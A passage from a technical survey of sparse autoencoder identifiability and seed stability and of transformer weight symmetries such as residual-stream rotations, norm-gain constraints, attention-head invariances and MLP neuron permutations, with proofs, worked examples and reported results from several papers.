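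Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the spark condition to TopK SAEs. The condition holds if the encoder undoes the decoder, meaning that decoding any code with at most k active latents and then encoding the result gives the code back. Two different codes of this kind cannot then decode to the same vector, because the encoder returns only one code for each vector. If two SAEs of the same size meet the condition and reconstruct the data exactly, and the data are varied enough, Hillar and Sommer's theorem implies that the two dictionaries are the same except for the order and scale of their features. Researchers can measure the reconstruction error and how well the encoder undoes the decoder, but they cannot check whether the data are varied enough, because that depends on the unknown true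 codes.

Large SAEs often split one feature into several. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, define identifiability in a way that allows for splitting and for an unknown number of features. Let v_1, …, v_n be the true features and u_1, …, u_m the features of a rival dictionary that produces the same data. The true features are ε-identifiable if, for every rival, one can sort its features into separate groups G_1, …, G_n so that

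cos(v_i, Σ_{j in G_i} ω_j·u_j) ≥ 1 − ε for every i

with non-negative weights ω_j. If m equals n, each group has one member and the dictionaries match one to one. If m is larger, a true feature may break into parts, as when a feature for dates becomes one for years and one for months, but the parts must still add up to the original direction.

Chen and colleagues prove that features are identifiable in this sense if each input contains at most a fixed number of features, no feature is negligibly weak when present, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and features rarely occur together. The last condition is the most demanding. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 131,000 features, 1/√n is about 0.3%, and surely more than 0.3% of the inputs that contain a feature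 for French text also contain one for accented letters. The limit also matters outside the proof. In a simulation with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 6%, the share of features that their own training method recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 6%.

The guarantee is only asymptotic, so ε shrinks as the problem grows but has no known value for a particular SAE. It also applies only to alternatives that satisfy the same four conditions.

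Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, exactly solve a simple SAE that has no biases, has encoder rows equal to its decoder columns, and is trained only to minimise reconstruction error. When the true features are so rare that almost every non-zero input contains just one, the best decoder columns are the true directions, and this solution is unique if there are as many latents as features. A ReLU SAE also computes the right codes if no two true directions have a positive cosine similarity.

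Errors arise when two features are present at once. Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, latent 1 receives 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Latent 2 receives 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero. Both strengths could be recovered from the input, since only one mixture of at most two of these features produces it, but this encoder gets both wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a later presentation of the work by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, calls the two errors feature shrinking and feature vanishing, and concludes that standard SAEs generally fail unless the true features are extremely sparse.

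Their 2025 paper calls extreme sparsity necessary as well as sufficient for recovery, but its counterexamples show only that recovery can fail without it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which picks the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore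 weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why SAEs may not recover the same features each time. It lets the encoder and decoder have separate weights, as most SAEs do. When there are more latents than features, many parameter settings reconstruct every feature perfectly, including some where no latent points along any true feature. Training can also get stuck at a worse solution. For example, with two perpendicular features and two latents, latent 1 may respond to both features and output their average, (0.5, 0.5), while latent 2 never fires. Small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, do not reduce the error.

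### When the dictionary is fixed but the codes are not

Nelson and colleagues proved that the codes could differ between runs even if every run produced the same dictionary. Their proof uses two perpendicular directions and two more that lie between them in the same plane. Any vector between the inner pair is a positive combination of either pair, so a TopK SAE could use either pair to represent it.

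To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues borrow the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. It requires that decoding roughly preserves the length of a code:

(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z and some small δ. Suppose that two codes z and z′ both reconstruct the same input to within a distance r. Their reconstructions are then at most 2r apart, so ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≤ 2r. The left-hand inequality, applied to z − z′, gives

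‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2r / √(1 − δ)

For a code that uses only two latents, the smallest possible δ is the absolute value of the cosine between their columns. The codes can differ by at most 2r if the columns are perpendicular, but by up to 20r if the cosine is 0.99.

Checking every combination of latents is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues impose the condition only on the combinations formed by taking two inputs from the data and including every latent active on either one. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this approximate version and reconstruct well, both their dictionaries and their codes nearly match, with a gap that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof also requires varied data. For instance, no two latents may always fire together, and the activations of latents that fire together must vary independently enough to fill a region of positive volume. The researchers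 discovered that their original version of this last assumption was too weak while translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

### Which assumptions do real activations break?

All of these guarantees depend on the kind of data the SAE receives. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead assumes no true dictionary and derives conditions that every local minimum of the standard loss must satisfy, given an L1 penalty, non-negative activations and unit-length columns. Penalising z_i·‖d_i‖ instead of fixing the column lengths gives the same solutions up to scale.

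For two latents whose columns are at an angle θ, the condition is simple. Let m_2 be the average activation of latent 2, and suppose latent 2 is sometimes off. Then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

(z_2 − m_2) / m_2

over the inputs on which latent 1 is off. Independent sparse features pass easily. While latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes off as well, which gives −1, and sometimes fires at more than twice its average, which gives more than 1. This range covers every possible cosine.

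If latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does, as a "dog" latent would with a "mammal" latent, then the expression equals −1 whenever latent 1 is off. This forces cos θ to be 1, so the two latents point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate directions for a general concept and a special case that fires only alongside it.

If "mammal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions and a dog contributes 1 along each, the sparsity penalty for using both latents is 2. The penalty for using one latent along their sum is only √2, or about 1.41. The dog latent therefore includes the mammal direction, and the mammal latent does not fire on dogs. This is called feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose mention that a latent for words starting with L may fail to fire on "lion" because the SAE has a separate latent for that word. Dorrell explains feature splitting in the same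 way. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for its letters and digits. The host model may still represent the general concept even if the SAE has no latent for it.

Correlated features also cause feature hedging, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known failures of SAEs. It affects SAEs too narrow to give every feature a latent. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 whenever feature f_1 is present, and half of those inputs also contain f_2, which has no latent of its own. The decoder column that minimises the squared error is the average input, f_1 + 0.5·f_2. If the features are perpendicular and have length 1, this column's cosine with f_1 is 0.89. As with absorption, the same error may appear with every seed, so retraining would not reveal it.

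Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can learn different latents when a feature is multidimensional. For example, a host model might store the time of day as a point on a circle. A few latent directions could cover the circle, but the same directions rotated by ten degrees would work equally well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Usha Bhalla and co-authors that such concepts have several valid descriptions, so latents should be expected to differ between seeds.

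Real SAEs also reconstruct too poorly for the bounds to constrain the codes much. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.166 on inputs scaled to length 1, so the typical error vector had a length of about 0.4. With r = 0.4, the bound above allows two codes to differ by at least 0.8, which is almost the length of the input.

### How much do retrained SAEs agree?

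The theorems do not establish whether different runs recover the same features from real activations, so researchers measure agreement directly. Because latents have no fixed order, researchers must first pair the latents of one run with those of another. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A rule that requires less computation matches each latent to its closest counterpart, even if several latents share one.

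*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) computes three scores from such pairings. The first is the average cosine between each latent and its closest counterpart, and the second is the share of latents for which that cosine exceeds 0.7. The third and strictest, from Paulo and Belrose, uses separate pairings for the encoder rows and the decoder columns. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7.

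Song and colleagues propose an average, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with m columns each, it is

PW-MCC = max over pairings π of (1/m)·Σ_i |cos(d_i, d′_π(i))|

Cosines ignore length, and the pairing removes order. Both SAEs read the same host model, so rotations of the host play no part.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and found that the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The cosine similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of latents with no real counterpart. Adding more seeds increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a much wider SAE.

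Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with identical data and different starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder column whose cosine similarity with that latent's own column was at least 0.7. Latents reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but few were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of runs.

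| Study | Host model and location | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Share of other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
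| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean cosine of paired columns | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 4,096 | Mean cosine of paired columns | 0.81 |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because some results are average cosines and others are the share of latents whose cosine passes a threshold. If 70% of pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.45, the average is 0.80, but only 70% of latents pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues report a similarly uneven spread, with about 83% of pairs above 0.58 and the worst below 0.12. Raising the threshold also lowers the share of latents counted as stable, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for every type of SAE they tested.

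The pairing algorithm makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues matched nearly the same latents with the Hungarian algorithm as with the closest-counterpart rule, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice barely changed their figures. Training time cannot explain the low figures either. Longer training increases agreement, and Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on at least eight times as many tokens as the other three studies used in their main experiments.

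Width is a more likely cause. When Paulo and Belrose varied the number of latents on one host model, the features of wider SAEs matched less well between runs. A simulation by Song and colleagues suggests why. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The best match for each true feature had an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77. Several latents fitted the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. Differences between wide SAEs therefore do not prove that they missed the true features. With too few latents (80 for 800 true features), the average cosine fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

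Studies disagree about which activation function gives the most consistent features. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven designs. Paulo and Belrose, Chen and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent than TopK. In the GPT-2 experiments, 76–81% of the ReLU latents were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, while 50–62% of the TopK latents were stable and 5–12% were unstable.

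Differences in method probably account for much of this. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest PW-MCC and averaged over all latents. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered the average. Chen and colleagues looked only at the latents that responded most strongly, which excludes most latents of this kind.

SAEs may also agree more across training runs because they describe the data more simply. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU SAEs explained 83% of the variance and TopK SAEs about 89%, both with roughly 60 active latents. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97 and ReLU with 0.63. The ReLU result is close to chance, because in eight dimensions the closest of 16 random directions to any given one typically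 has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.7.

The encoder is another source of variation. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) studied the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column, which stays the same if one is multiplied by a positive number and the other is divided by it. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to zero for many latents. Forcing it to equal 1 for every latent made dictionaries trained from different seeds on Gemma 2 2B agree more, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

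### Which latents come back, and do they fire on the same inputs?

Common latents are much more reproducible than rare ones. Song and colleagues sorted matched pairs of latents from two Pythia SAEs by how often they fired. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens to 0.96 for those that fired most often. A language model also rated the similarity of the paired latents' automatically written descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for well-matched pairs and 1.7 for the worst-matched.

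In GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To make up for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often concerned phrases or groups of meanings.

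A latent with no match in another run can still look meaningful. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and fired on fragments of words. Someone who trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the country-name latent, even though the second SAE did not learn it.

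Two SAEs can have similar decoder columns but activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of two SAEs by their decoder columns, then measured the overlap between the codes' supports, which is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. For TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, the matched columns had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap was only 0.40. Each code had 40 active latents, so on a typical input about 23 were the same in both runs and 17 were not.

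A better encoder did not solve this. When Nelson and colleagues recomputed the codes for the trained dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard search algorithm, the overlap dropped to 0.35. An SAE that allowed negative activations did better, with a dictionary cosine of 0.87 and an overlap of 0.63. A version with a five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but its overlap was only 0.38 on Pythia, compared with 0.997 on simulated data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, though their SAEs may also have been too small.

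A more practical test is whether removing a matched latent has the same effect in both runs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies this test to DINOv2, an image model, and finds that the share of matched pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share of pairs with a high decoder cosine, and checking whether steering with matched latents also has the same effect in both runs.

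### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

If a latent from one run does not reappear in another, the second run may lack that direction entirely, or it may represent the same region of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They computed the subspace that best fitted the decoder columns of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in one GPT-2 run. That subspace also fitted the unstable columns of other runs well, even though the individual columns did not match.

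This is rotational indeterminacy again, confined to one block of features. As in factor analysis, mixing the block's directions and adjusting their activations to match leaves the block's total contribution unchanged. If the block's contributions are spread almost evenly in all directions, no version is much sparser than the others, and runs with different seeds can learn different ones. The data then fix the subspace and the block's total contribution, but not the individual latents.

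Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input contained eight features. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for these 20 features. Inputs that contain only one feature from the plane still reveal its direction, and the researchers recovered some of the true directions by grouping inputs with one active unstable latent.

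The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the shared subspace is large. The unstable columns have an effective rank (the number of dimensions they substantially use) of 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of the variance of evenly scattered vectors, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable latent.

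More training does not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A more effective remedy was to pool the latents from several runs, remove duplicates and start a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

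Seed studies compare trained SAEs with each other, but Korznikov and colleagues compared them with SAEs in which part of the network stays random, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they froze the decoder columns at random directions and trained the rest. In another, they froze the encoder rows. In a "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder columns but kept each column's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

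The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones, explaining 79% of the variance against 85%. A language model's descriptions of their latents predicted the latents' activity with 88% accuracy, against 90%. In a test that edits one fact about a city while leaving others alone, they matched or beat the fully trained SAEs. SAEs with completely frozen decoders did worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on the editing test, where fully trained SAEs scored about 0.73. But with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. On a test of whether a single latent can detect a concept such as sentiment, even the completely frozen SAEs equalled the trained ones at one sparsity level.

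The soft-frozen SAEs can still learn a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 with its random start allows a column to turn by 37 degrees. For example, a column can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular true feature, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. The soft-frozen result is therefore less damaging than it sounds, and the completely frozen versions are a cleaner test of what random directions can do. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current benchmarks, not as a judgment on SAEs.

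Both kinds of frozen decoder would show low agreement between seeds. Even if two soft-frozen columns from unrelated random starts each turned as far as possible towards the same feature, their cosine would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also leaves decoder columns close to where they started. If the starting directions were independent, this cannot be true of most latents in the GPT-2 experiments, because most reappeared with cosines above 0.7. It could still be true of many latents in the Llama SAE, where 70% had no match.

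Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed. Measuring agreement between seeds therefore revealed a failure that the description scores did not show.

It can also give false reassurance if the runs are not independent. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their columns to examples from the data, seemed unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about matches between layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, because all of its SAEs started from the same seed.

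## Which changes to a transformer's weights move its activations but not its behaviour?

Seed experiments retrain the SAE on a fixed host model. But many different sets of weights compute the same function as the host model, and switching to another set changes the activations the SAE learns from. The possible changes depend on the location in the network, because a different operation follows each location.

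A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token in an embedding table and putting it in the residual stream. Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feedforward layer, processes each token separately. Both follow the same pattern:

x_new = x + W_out · F(W_in · RMSNorm(x))

W_in is the layer's input matrices, W_out is its output matrix, and F is the computation between them. After the last layer, the stream passes through one more RMSNorm and then the final matrix W_head, whose output scores are called logits.

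### Rotating the residual stream

Let R be any orthogonal matrix. We want new weights that change the residual stream from x to Rx everywhere but leave the logits the same. RMSNorm(x) = G·n(x), where n(x) = x / RMS(x) is the division step and G is the diagonal matrix of gains.

An orthogonal matrix preserves length. It follows that RMS(Rx) = RMS(x), and therefore

n(Rx) = Rx / RMS(x) = R·n(x)

The gains are an obstacle, because they act on individual coordinates. But W_in·G·n(x) is the same as (W_in·G)·n(x), so we can multiply the gains into W_in and set the gains themselves to 1. If we then replace W_in·G with W_in·G·Rᵀ, the layer computes

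W_in·G·Rᵀ·R·n(x) = W_in·G·n(x)

which is what it computed originally. F receives the same input and returns the same output. Finally, we replace W_out with R·W_out, so that the layer adds Ry to the stream where it used to add y. Since Rx + Ry = R(x + y), the next layer also receives a rotated stream, and the argument repeats.

| Part of the model | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Each embedding vector e | R·e |
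| Query, key and value matrices; MLP input matrices | W·G·Rᵀ |
| Attention and MLP output matrices, with their biases | R·W and R·b |
| Final matrix W_head | W_head·G·Rᵀ |

In each row, G holds the gains of the RMSNorm step just before that matrix. Biases on the input matrices don't change. This is the theorem behind SliceGPT, a compression method. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its least important directions line up with individual coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. A model that uses one matrix for both the embedding table and W_head needs two separate matrices afterwards, because the gains of the last RMSNorm go into W_head only.

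All layers must share the same R, because Rx + R′y is not a rotated copy of x + y when R and R′ differ. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small, randomly initialised transformer. A shared rotation left the next-token probabilities essentially unchanged, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them significantly.

Engineers use this freedom to change the values of individual coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, a few coordinates of the MLP inputs take far larger values than the rest, which makes the activations hard to store with few bits. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) removed these outliers by rotating the stream, without changing the model's output. The outliers therefore depend on the coordinates used to write the model, and the model doesn't need them to compute its output.

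In a second application, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (*Privacy from Symmetry*, 2026) had a user rotate the embedding vectors with a secret R before sending them to a server that runs the rotated model. Without the rotation, an attacker who compared vectors with the public embedding table could identify over 35% of tokens, counting a token as identified if it was among the ten best guesses. With the rotation, the strongest attack they tried identified at most 1.3%. They warn that the rotation still exposes every vector's length, the distances between vectors and the attention scores to the server, because no rotation changes them.

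### One overall scale

We can also scale the whole stream by a positive constant without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose we multiply every embedding vector, output matrix and output bias by the same positive number c. The stream then starts as cx instead of x. Each layer divides its input by the root mean square, which removes c, so it computes the same thing as before until its output matrix and bias, which now add cy instead of y. The sum is c(x + y), and the last RMSNorm removes c before W_head. The gains don't affect this, so we don't need to fold them into other weights.

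In practice there is one small complication. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations add a small constant ε under the square root:

n(x) = x / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

Rotation remains an exact symmetry, as Yukhimchuk and colleagues prove for a version with a single gain, because it does not change the sum of squares. Scaling is only approximate, because multiplying the stream by c has the same effect as replacing ε with ε/c². If ε is 0.00001 and the mean square of the coordinates is 1, doubling the stream changes the normalised vector by about four parts in a million. Multiplying ε by c² as well would make the scaling symmetry exact.

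So the absolute length of a residual stream vector carries no information about behaviour, but the ratio of two lengths is the same for every c.

### When the gains stay where they are

Folding the gains into other weights changes how the model is stored. If the norm layers must keep their gains, as one number per coordinate, far fewer rotations preserve the model's behaviour, and Sweeney proves which ones do.

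The new norm layer, with gains G′, has to turn the rotated input into the rotated version of the old output. This requires

G′·R = R·G

The entries in row i and column j give g′_i·R_ij = R_ij·g_j, so R_ij can be non-zero only where g′_i equals g_j. If all the gains are different, each row of R has one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because R is orthogonal. R is then a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and may flip the sign of some of them. The gains are reordered in the same way but keep their signs.

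The toy input x = (1.2, 1.6) illustrates this. Dividing by its root mean square gives (0.85, 1.13), and gains of 2 and 1 turn that into (1.70, 1.13). The quarter turn used earlier is a signed permutation. It changes the normalised input to (−1.13, 0.85), and with the gains swapped the output is (−1.13, 1.70), which is exactly the old output after a quarter turn. For a turn of 45 degrees, the gain matrix would have to become

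R·G·Rᵀ = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5]

The entries off the diagonal mix the two coordinates, and a list of two gains has no place for them.

Many norm layers share one residual stream, so the same R must work for all of them. R can mix two coordinates only if their gains are equal in every norm layer. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models, including Llama-3.2-1B and TinyLlama. Some layers had hundreds of coordinates with tied gains, but no pair was tied in every layer, so R can only be a signed permutation in these models.

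Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing and adds a learned offset at the end. Because of the subtraction, flipping the sign of one coordinate can change the others. For example, the vector (1, 3) has an average of 2, so subtraction gives (−1, 1). Flipping the second coordinate gives (1, −3), whose average is −1, so subtraction gives (2, −2) instead of (−1, −1). Flipping every sign at once does work if the offset changes sign too, so the remaining changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together.

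SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) describes a conversion after which LayerNorm models can still be rotated freely. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the conversion builds it into the embedding table and the preceding output matrices. This leaves an RMSNorm step whose gains and offsets can be moved into the following weights.

To check the theorem, Sweeney applied random relabelings to seven models in 32-bit arithmetic and recorded the largest change in any logit. Sweeney used signed permutations only where the theorem permits them.

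| Model and change | Largest logit change |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, signed permutation | 0.000128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, signed permutation | 0.000101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, signed permutation | 0.000074 |
| BERT-base (LayerNorm), permutation | 0.000023 |
| GPT-2 (LayerNorm), independent sign flips | 105.8 |
| TinyLlama with output biases added but left untransformed | 10.1 |

The changes in the first four rows are rounding errors. The last two rows are controls that break the rules, and they show that the test can detect a wrong transformation.

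The signs also matter when averaging the weights of two models. Sweeney averaged TinyLlama with a copy of itself whose weights had been reordered and sign-flipped. Both models compute the same function, but the loss rose by as much as 6.36 along the path between their weights. Undoing only the reordering left a rise of 6.47, while undoing the sign flips as well removed it.

The rotation theorem and the signed-permutation theorem are compatible because they define "the same model" differently. Any rotation is allowed if only the function has to stay the same, but only signed permutations are allowed if the stored gains must also keep their format. Yukhimchuk and colleagues removed this difference by building transformers with one gain per norm layer instead of one per coordinate. Every rotation is then exact without folding, and after fine-tuning the models' perplexity (a measure of prediction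 error) was only 0.4% higher.

A rotated model may also start to behave differently from the original if training continues. The AdamW optimiser keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. A signed permutation only reorders these averages, but Sweeney shows that converting them under a general rotation requires information about pairs of weights, which AdamW does not store. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that Adam makes individual coordinates special.

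### Stretching coordinates after the norm

Some researchers train SAEs on a layer's normalised input, G·n(x), instead of on the stream. Gain folding changes these activations. Coordinate i goes from g_i·x_i / RMS(x) to x_i / RMS(x), and the layer's weights absorb the factor g_i.

Folding is a special case of a more general rescaling. We can multiply gain i by any non-zero number a_i and divide column i of every matrix that uses this input by a_i. For an attention layer, those are the query, key and value matrices. The multipliers can differ between coordinates and layers, and the residual stream does not change.

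Unlike a rotation, this stretches the space. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first gain turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Angles between directions at this site therefore depend on how the model happens to divide its weights between the gains and the next matrix.

### Inside an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's normalised vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is their attention score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights p_1, p_2, … that add up to 1, and the head adds

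W_O·(p_1·v_1 + p_2·v_2 + …)

to the stream. The weights p are plain numbers, so any matrix passes straight through the sum. Take any invertible matrix A, replace W_V with A·W_V, and replace W_O with W_O·A⁻¹:

W_O·A⁻¹·(p_1·A·v_1 + p_2·A·v_2 + …) = W_O·(p_1·v_1 + p_2·v_2 + …)

Each head can have its own A. The QuaRot method uses an orthogonal A to spread out large values. An arbitrary A can also change the angles and lengths of value vectors in almost any way. The product W_O·W_V does not change, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) treats such products as the proper description of a head.

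Queries and keys have the same freedom in models like GPT-2, which add information about position to the embeddings. If q becomes Aq and k becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀk, the score is

(Aq)ᵀ·(A⁻¹)ᵀ·k = qᵀ·Aᵀ·(A⁻¹)ᵀ·k = qᵀk

Most current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts between the weights and the dot product. RoPE splits the coordinates of a query or key into pairs and turns pair j by an angle t·θ_j, where t is the token's position and θ_j is a fixed speed for that pair. Let P_t be the matrix that performs all these turns. The score between a query at position t and a key at position s is

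(P_t·q)ᵀ·(P_s·k) = qᵀ·P_(s−t)·k

so it depends on the distance between the tokens but not on their absolute positions.

Now replace q with Aq and k with Bk. The score stays the same for all queries and keys only if

Aᵀ·P_τ·B = P_τ for every distance τ

At distance zero P_τ is the identity, which gives B = (A⁻¹)ᵀ, as before. Substituting this into the condition for other distances gives Aᵀ·P_τ = P_τ·Aᵀ, so A has to commute with every RoPE rotation. A cannot move content between pairs, because the content would then rotate at the wrong speed. Within a pair, the only matrices that commute with planar rotations are rotations combined with a scale factor. In each pair, queries and keys can therefore rotate together by any angle, and the queries can be scaled up if the keys are scaled down by the same factor.

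Stretching just one coordinate of a RoPE pair in the query can change the attention score, even if the same coordinate of the key is shrunk to compensate. Let q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1), and let A double the first coordinate of q while B halves the first coordinate of k. At distance zero the score is 0 with and without the change. At a distance where RoPE makes a quarter turn, k becomes (−1, 0), so the score is −1 without the change. With the change it is −2, because A doubles q but B has no effect on k, whose first coordinate was 0 before the rotation.

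*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives this derivation in general form and notes that coordinate pairs that rotate at exactly the same speed could mix with each other. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free numbers that remain. A head with 128 coordinates has 128 of them with RoPE (an angle and a scale for each of 64 pairs), compared with 16,384 without it. Query heads that share a key head must also share these numbers. RoPE does not act on values, so each head keeps its full set of invertible maps for them, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds.

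The list of such changes depends on small details of the architecture. For example, some models apply RMSNorm to queries and keys before RoPE. *FPTQuant* (2025) points out that if this RMSNorm has a separate gain for each coordinate, rotations within coordinate pairs no longer commute with it. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete characterisation of the symmetries of standard transformers, with and without RoPE.

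### MLP neurons

Far fewer weight changes preserve behaviour in the hidden units of an MLP, usually called neurons, than inside an attention head, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A simple MLP computes W_2·φ(W_1·h + b), where h is its normalised input and φ is the nonlinear function. Reordering the neurons never changes the output, as long as the rows of W_1, the entries of b and the columns of W_2 are reordered in the same way.

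With ReLU, each neuron's input can also be scaled by its own positive factor a, because ReLU(a·u) = a·ReLU(u) and dividing the neuron's output weights by a cancels the factor. SiLU and GELU do not allow this. Doubling the input to SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.73 to 1.76. For GELU, the function in GPT-2, Theus and colleagues list reordering the neurons as the only symmetry.

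Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP with two input matrices. Neuron i has the activation

SiLU(gate_i) · up_i

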